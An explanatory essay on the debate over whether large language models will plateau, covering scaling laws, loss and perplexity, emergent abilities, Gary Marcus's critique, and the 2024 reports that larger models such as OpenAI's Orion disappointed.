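# Will large language models stop improving? The plateau debate, 2020 to 2026

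## What it means for a language model to improve

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and do office work. Since 2022 the models have passed human performance on a growing list of tasks, while critics have said every year, in some form, that the models are close to as good as they will get.

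The claim at issue is that language models may stop improving and still be ahead of people on many tasks. Both can be true because improvement is measured by comparing this year's models with last year's, not with people. A pocket calculator today does long division no better than one from 1980 did, but both are faster at it than any person.

In August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". A plateau would not have made the models of that month any less capable. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model rises roughly fivefold each year, and wonders whether developers will at some point stop because the models are good enough and the next step is too expensive.

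Much of the quarrel turns on the word "improve", which covers several different things. They come from different stages of a model's making.

### From pretraining to use

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 uses about 100,000, according to Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

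In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens. At each position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason from the text itself, because they help with prediction. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction.

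Post-training covers everything after that. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out the order of the stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives sizes for the version with 7 billion parameters. That model read 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 100 billion in "midtraining", and then learned to handle texts of up to 65,000 tokens at once. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers. The model then learned which kind of answer to prefer from about 200,000 pairs, each with one answer better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempted about 105,000 problems, a program checked the answers, and training made whatever had led to correct answers more likely.

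Developers choose what to reward, so post-training usually aims at particular kinds of work. For its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and software tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The Olmo researchers also tried applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model, training separate versions for mathematics, code and following instructions.

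The last stage is inference, when people use the model. Its parameters normally stay fixed, but its results can still change. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more compute (arithmetic operations) and often does better. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it files and tools and lets it work over many turns.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the later methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If the later stages only draw out what pretraining put in, a halt in pretraining would eventually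 halt their progress too. If they add abilities of their own, models could keep improving for years on the same base.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the number that pretraining pushes down, and Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.10. Take the natural logarithm of 0.10 and change its sign, and the result is 2.30. A probability of 0.20 would have given 1.61, and complete certainty would have given 0. Now do the same for the other tokens. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", and "like" 0.30 after "I really", their figures are 3.00 and 1.20. The average of the three is 2.17, and that average is the loss. In general, for N tokens,

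L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, here about 8.7. The model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity", which is the same quantity.

A program that assigned equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. Ord estimates that a predictor that used only how common each token is would still have about 11 bits of uncertainty per token, which corresponds to a loss of about 7.6. A model has to use context to get a lower loss than that.

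Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a good score on training text might reflect memory. A loss figure means little unless the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are also known. A tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces gives the model many easy guesses, because the end of a half-finished word is usually obvious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists this among the reasons raw scores from different families of models are hard to compare.

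### Four kinds of improvement

Prediction, general ability, task capability and usefulness in practice can each rise or level off while the others do something else.

Loss measures only how well the base model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lower loss usually goes with better answers. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight models of 150 million parameters. The seven trained on altered copies of their text all beat the one trained without them on average across five tests, though ranking the models by loss did not give quite the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Sometimes a model with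 lower loss does worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers, on the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports similar reversals after fine-tuning in some of its models, which had around a billion parameters or fewer.

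Experiments that small are weak evidence about the best models. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. So about half of the progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%, came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading companies' closed models, but at least one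 pair of those also shows a gain without better prediction. OpenAI built its reasoning model o3 on the base model of GPT-4o, according to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. The two have about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

These results are evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of improvement. They do not refute Pachocki, who could reply that reinforcement learning drew out abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had.

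General ability is how well a model handles kinds of problem that its training did not cover. It is what people usually mean by "smarter", and it is close to the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, because once a test becomes well known, developers can train models for the skills it tests. A combined score such as the ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, seemingly with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which the companies had targeted and where a program can check the answers. The acceleration could therefore have happened because models became smarter or because developers became better at training them for mathematics and code.

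Task capability is how well a model does a specified kind of task, however it acquired the skill. Whether the skill came from broad understanding or from a hundred thousand practice contracts makes no difference to someone who needs a contract checked, but it matters a great deal for predicting what else the model can do. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described general-purpose systems that excelled in complex settings but failed at simple ones, such as counting objects.

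A model's usefulness in practice also depends on its price, its speed, its harness and how much checking its output needs. Usefulness can rise sharply even when ability improves only slightly. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from the previous November had become only "incrementally better", but that this suddenly opened up much harder coding problems. High benchmark scores can also fail to translate into practical use. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in the real world.

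An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. A firm uses a model for a bookkeeping job of 100 steps, and one wrong step spoils the job. A year later the developer releases a new version on the same base model, so loss is unchanged. More reinforcement learning on bookkeeping has raised the accuracy of a single step from 99% to 99.9%. The score on an exam of one-step questions rises by less than a point, and a reviewer could fairly write that progress has stalled. The new version does no better than the old one on unfamiliar puzzles. But the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly has risen from 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, so the firm now redoes about one job in ten by hand, where it used to redo most of them.

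*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can finish if every step has the same chance of success and the model never corrects an error. With accuracy p per step, the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The formula is not a forecast, because real models catch some of their mistakes and their errors tend to cluster. It does show that the length of task a model can finish can grow quickly even as gains on short questions shrink.

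### What "plateau" can mean

A plateau is a lasting period in which some measure of new models' performance stops rising. The term is clear only when the speaker specifies the measure, the period and the models.

How much a language model appears to improve depends on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its 2026 announcement of the model, lists the model's scores beside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 94.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 60.9 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Those two results alone would suggest a plateau, but the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science.

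The choice of period can also reverse a conclusion about whether models are improving. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An observer with that chart in December 2025 would have had good reason to say that pretraining at OpenAI had levelled off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that within months pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as before. Capability kept improving during the years when prediction changed little, and Epoch AI dates a near-doubling in the growth rate of the best ECI score to April 2024.

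How fast models seem to improve also depends on which models are counted. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI record by company and found that the 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. A statement about "the frontier" may thus describe only the leading company. Companies also have unreleased models. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than any of its public ones, so a company's best model may still be improving when its public models are not.

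Even with all three named, a flattening curve has several possible causes. Progress may be slowing, with each new model adding less than the one before. Or the measure may be approaching a limit. Loss has a limit because many words can sensibly follow "I really like", and even the best predictor could not always predict the right one. A training method might also have a limit, if more compute and data stopped producing better models.

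Scores may also stop rising because the test has run out of hard questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to separate from chance and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. If five top models all score about 96%, the test has probably run out of hard questions. If they all score about 40%, plenty of hard questions remain, and either the models have stopped improving or the test is too noisy to tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues say the two conditions are often hard to separate in practice. They use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so their saturation index can also be high for models clustered at 40%.

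If newer models pull ahead on harder questions, the old test had become too easy to show their improvement. Counting errors also helps when scores are near the top of a test. The small rise from 94.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond removed about a quarter of the wrong answers. Telling a slowdown from a ceiling is more difficult, because the two look alike while they are happening. It requires a prior expectation of how fast the measure should move, which researchers have had for loss since 2020.

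## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws and the first predictions of a limit

That expectation comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many smaller models and use to predict the loss of a larger one. The best-known early laws appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Jared Kaplan was then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.

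### The laws of 2020

The team trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. On pages kept out of training, the loss followed a power law. As long as data and compute were plentiful, multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor cut the loss by the same percentage at any size tested. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%, and doubling the data cut it by 6% if the model was large enough. Ten times the compute, divided in the best way between model and data, cut it by 11%. The shape of the network mattered much less, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

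Developers could also use the laws to decide how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text, because a large model needs fewer tokens than a small one to reach the same loss. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3, released later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher followed with 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, but neither was trained on more text than GPT-3.

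The 2020 paper also contains an early prediction of a limit. The researchers pointed out that real loss cannot keep falling towards zero, as a pure power law does. They also noticed that two of their laws would eventually conflict. Their recipe added data so slowly that, at some scale, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two curves crossed at a loss of about 1.7, with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The researchers warned that these sizes could be off by a factor of ten. They conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point, which they thought was still many orders of magnitude away. Within two years Gopher had used about two thirds of that compute, and other researchers were about to show that the recipe was wrong.

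### Chinchilla's correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and analysed the results in three ways. All three analyses indicated that a model twice as large should be trained on about twice as much text.

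They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest when the lowering ends at about the same time as the training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This distorted the estimate of how much a given amount of data would lower the loss. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

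Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula that is still the usual starting point:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

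To test the formula, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, A/N^a is 0.083 and B/D^b is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher used the same amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Its A/N^a is only 0.05, but its B/D^b is 0.25, so its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99.

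Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on tests, although DeepMind used no more compute to train it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In 2021, professional forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to score 63.4%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

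The published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They had become suspicious because the original paper's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, yet Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter, and the paper's other two analyses also gave about 20. The new fit gives about 20 as well. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and had stopped too early as a result. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text had made the fit even worse.

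The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to two hypothetical successors, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens of the model before it. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each successor requires about a hundred times as much compute as the model before it.

| Parameters and tokens | Compute | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
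|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 10,000× | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit on either | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The advice to developers still held after the correction, but the floor, or best possible loss, rose by about 0.12. Under the original constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by the same amount. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor with the 2022 figures and 0.16 above it with the 2024 figures. Both floors also apply only to one collection of text and one tokenizer, so I would not trust this formula to show how close language models were to their limit.

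Later researchers have changed the formula too. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. On one large set of training runs, its prediction errors for models larger than those used for fitting were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Developers have moved even further from the 2022 recipe of twenty tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so training one for far longer can save money overall. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on more than 850 tokens per parameter. Training this way uses up text quickly, which raised the question of whether enough exists.

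### Why diminishing returns were no surprise

In the worked example, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance between the loss and its floor, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. A developer who follows the law exactly will therefore get a smaller improvement from each new model unless compute grows by ever larger factors. Kaplan and colleagues made this point in 2020, writing that because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

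This matters for nearly every later claim of a plateau, because the scaling law itself predicts shrinking gains in loss. If scaling had broken down, a new model's loss would lie clearly above the curve fitted to smaller models. Checking this requires the model's compute, its training data and its loss on a fixed text, and companies have seldom published all three.

It is also hard to judge from the loss alone how much a gain matters. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in fifty decides whether an answer is right, and that a new model raises its probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9 while predicting everything else as before. The average loss falls by only about 0.04, but the new model usually gets the answer right where the old one usually got it wrong. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, comparing loss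 to the growth of an economy, a smooth total that doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed many candidates for such hidden changes. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also worked only at scale, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

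Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show the risk of announcing a limit too early. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the network design or the training objective, and suggested a different kind of model as a remedy. Chinchilla also failed. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design as GPT-3, and it scored above chance. PaLM's training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the compute at which Kaplan's curves had crossed.

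Wei and colleagues wrote that some abilities might never emerge with scale and that others might emerge and then level off. Scale was also not the only way to gain abilities. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where models more than twice its size had not, possibly because of better training data. The researchers also found that on six tasks where accuracy stayed flat for small models and then rose sharply, the loss on the correct answers had already been falling as the small models got larger.

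*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) built an alternative explanation on that observation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about p^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from 3% to 33%, and raising it to 0.95 gives 77%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. Real models' arithmetic scores followed much the same curve.

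Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth curves. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model did slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

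They said they had not shown that real emergence was impossible, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on continuous internal measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the effect persists when the metric, question set and prompt are changed, and if something inside the model changes too. By that standard, some sudden jumps are probably real, though many of the famous ones were not.

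This dispute matters less to the plateau question than one might expect. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no value from four correct digits out of five, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers makes a model much more useful even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. On either account, a flat score on a hard test is weak evidence that models have stopped improving, because they may be improving in a way the test cannot yet measure. A flat score also does not mean that a jump is coming.

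### Marcus's argument

On 10 March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Its title became a slogan for critics of large models. Deep learning, the method behind these models, is the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus regarded it as a way to recognise patterns, useful where rough results will do but unreliable in situations unlike its training data. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who had poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

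Marcus had two objections to the scaling laws. First, the smooth improvement was in predicting words, which is different from comprehension. Second, the laws were observations that might stop holding, like the trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, rather than "universal laws like gravity". He also suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. He cited DeepMind's finding, from its work on Gopher, that scale helped less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google's finding, from its work on the model LaMDA, that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

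He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software uses. He pointed to a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He also cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combined a neural network with a classical search method.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That is a fair account of its main thesis, which could be true even if models kept improving for years. But Marcus also wrote in the essay that deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits", a claim that could be tested against the next models.

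A partial test came the same month, when the Chinchilla paper showed that Gopher had been trained on far too little text for its size. By the paper's formula, increasing the parameter count from GPT-3's 175 billion to Gopher's 280 billion, with training text held at 300 billion tokens, lowers the loss by less than 0.01. Some of what looked like a limit of deep learning may have been a mistake in how developers allocated compute. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without worked examples, compared with Gopher's 29.5%.

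Other results fitted Marcus's account better. Chinchilla's text was about as toxic as Gopher's. It did worse than Gopher on a few tests, including formal logic, college mathematics, mathematical induction and logical arguments. Marcus expected pattern recognition to lack similar abilities.

### What GPT-4 did and did not answer

A year after the essay, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a direct test of the scaling laws. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Marcus was right that the laws are only observations, but this one had held over another factor of 10,000 in compute. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's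 compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a subset of HumanEval, a programming test.

Test scores rose sharply as well. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 43.9% and GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 70.0%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% estimated for human experts. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. On school mathematics problems, the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, though OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice material in pretraining. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger. After these results, it was hard to argue that making models larger had stopped improving them in 2022.

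OpenAI found that the base model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the post-trained version. So for this generation and this kind of test, the gains seem to have come mainly from pretraining. It is unclear how much of that was due to scale, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, compute or training data. Better data or a better design could account for part of the gains.

GPT-4 did not settle Marcus's main thesis, because he could say that its remaining failures were the ones he had described, while defenders of scaling could expect the next, larger model to fix them. It still invented facts and made reasoning errors, as OpenAI acknowledged, and it did not learn from experience. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was also uneven. It scored no higher on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination or on two school English exams, and it did slightly worse on the AMC 10,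 a mathematics contest for school pupils. It ranked in the bottom 5% in competitive programming and solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the coding site LeetCode.

Neither expectation matched later events very well. Larger models disappointed many people in 2024, while the big gains in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws do not cover these methods because they describe the loss of base models.

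## 2024 to early 2025: reports that larger models were disappointing

OpenAI began work on Orion, its successor to GPT-4, as soon as GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected to see Orion around the middle of 2024, according to Wall Street Journal reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. It had not appeared by that autumn. In November, three news organisations reported that the next generation of models was a smaller advance than their developers had hoped.

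### The reports of November 2024

The Information published the first report, an article by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati on a slowing "rate of improvement" in OpenAI's basic models. Anonymous OpenAI employees told them that the gain from GPT-4 to OpenAI's Orion model was "far smaller" than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* summarised the article as saying that Orion handled language better than GPT-4 but did not consistently beat it at programming. Yet Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the reports in the newsletter The Batch. Loss falls fastest early in training, so it is easy to overestimate later gains from such an early result.

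*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters report, cited three unnamed people who described delays and disappointing results at several companies trying to beat GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for "the next thing".

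Bloomberg's report, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, described problems at all three companies. Two people said that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's target and that, as of late summer, it did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. One person said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, scored higher than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have produced.

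None of the insiders gave a loss, a benchmark score or an amount of compute, so nobody outside could check whether the new models had a higher loss than scaling laws predicted. The insiders were comparing the models with what their companies had hoped for. Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus were both better overall than their predecessors.

The hopes for Orion, which OpenAI eventually released as GPT-4.5, may also have been too high. OpenAI's researchers later explained on a company podcast that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about a hundred times more compute, according to Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5*. If the name is a guide, GPT-4.5 was half a step, or about ten times the compute of GPT-4. In the Chinchilla example above, a hundredfold increase closes half of the remaining distance to the floor, while a tenfold increase closes only about 30%. The law would therefore have predicted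 a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### What the companies answered

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters and Bloomberg. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". Anthropic had removed from its website a promise that Claude 3.5 Opus was "coming soon", and called the removal a marketing decision. It referred Bloomberg to a podcast with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he was not certain. He said a shortage of data was one thing that could stop progress.

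On 14 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" on the social network X. He did not elaborate, according to *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Hürriyet Daily News. The post may not contradict Sutskever, who was talking about scaling up pretraining, because Altman may have meant progress by any method. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer.

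Five days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a keynote (*Ignite KEY01 Full Transcript*, 2024) that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but empirical observations, like Moore's law, and that some scepticism was healthy because it would motivate new ideas. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), Gary Marcus, who had made the same comparison in 2022, welcomed the remark as an echo of his own argument. But Nadella did not say that the laws had failed, and in the same speech he said that a new scaling law was emerging for compute spent while a model answers. In January 2025, he said in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (Nadella, 2025) that the pretraining laws would continue to work but were becoming harder to follow, because the data, the models and the engineering problems were all getting bigger.

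Sutskever explained his view more fully that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing, but "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". But he thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a report of the talk reposted by Low (2024). He was predicting that pre-training would run out of new data, a narrower claim than that models would stop improving.

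All these speakers had money at stake. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor pointed out in a December 2024 essay, *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, that Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising funds, and to doubt it once he ran a start-up with far less capital. They advised readers to stop deferring to industry leaders' forecasts. I would give more weight to the anonymous employees, who had less to gain from calling their own companies' models disappointing.

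### Why a lower loss may not mean a new ability

Two of those essayists, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had warned in mid-2024 that people were misreading the scaling laws. The laws predict perplexity, but users mostly care whether a larger model can do something that a smaller one could not. No scaling law predicts which new abilities, if any, will appear at the next size. Perplexity could therefore keep falling as predicted while new abilities stopped appearing.

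Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested why adding training text might stop helping. Researchers disagree about whether language models can go beyond their training text or only learn the tasks it contains. If models only learn those tasks, more text stops helping once the training text covers every task people have written about. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards this view because models did poorly on tests of how efficiently they learn unfamiliar skills. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence.

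Narayanan and Kapoor did not think a trend line could show when scaling would end. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and no longer limited overall performance. They thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and that the answer would depend on business as much as on science.

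Narayanan and Kapoor were right that loss is not the same as ability, and Kaplan's team had given a similar warning about its own curves. But some abilities can be forecast even without a law for emergence. OpenAI had used much smaller models to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that abilities would become predictable if researchers found a measure that changes smoothly, but they thought such measures would be hard to find for tasks that combine several skills. The scaling laws are therefore decent evidence that a larger model will be better at some tasks, but poor evidence about which ones.

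### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" named GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". GPT-4.5 answered directly, without the long chain of reasoning that o1 used. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that outside experts guessed it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

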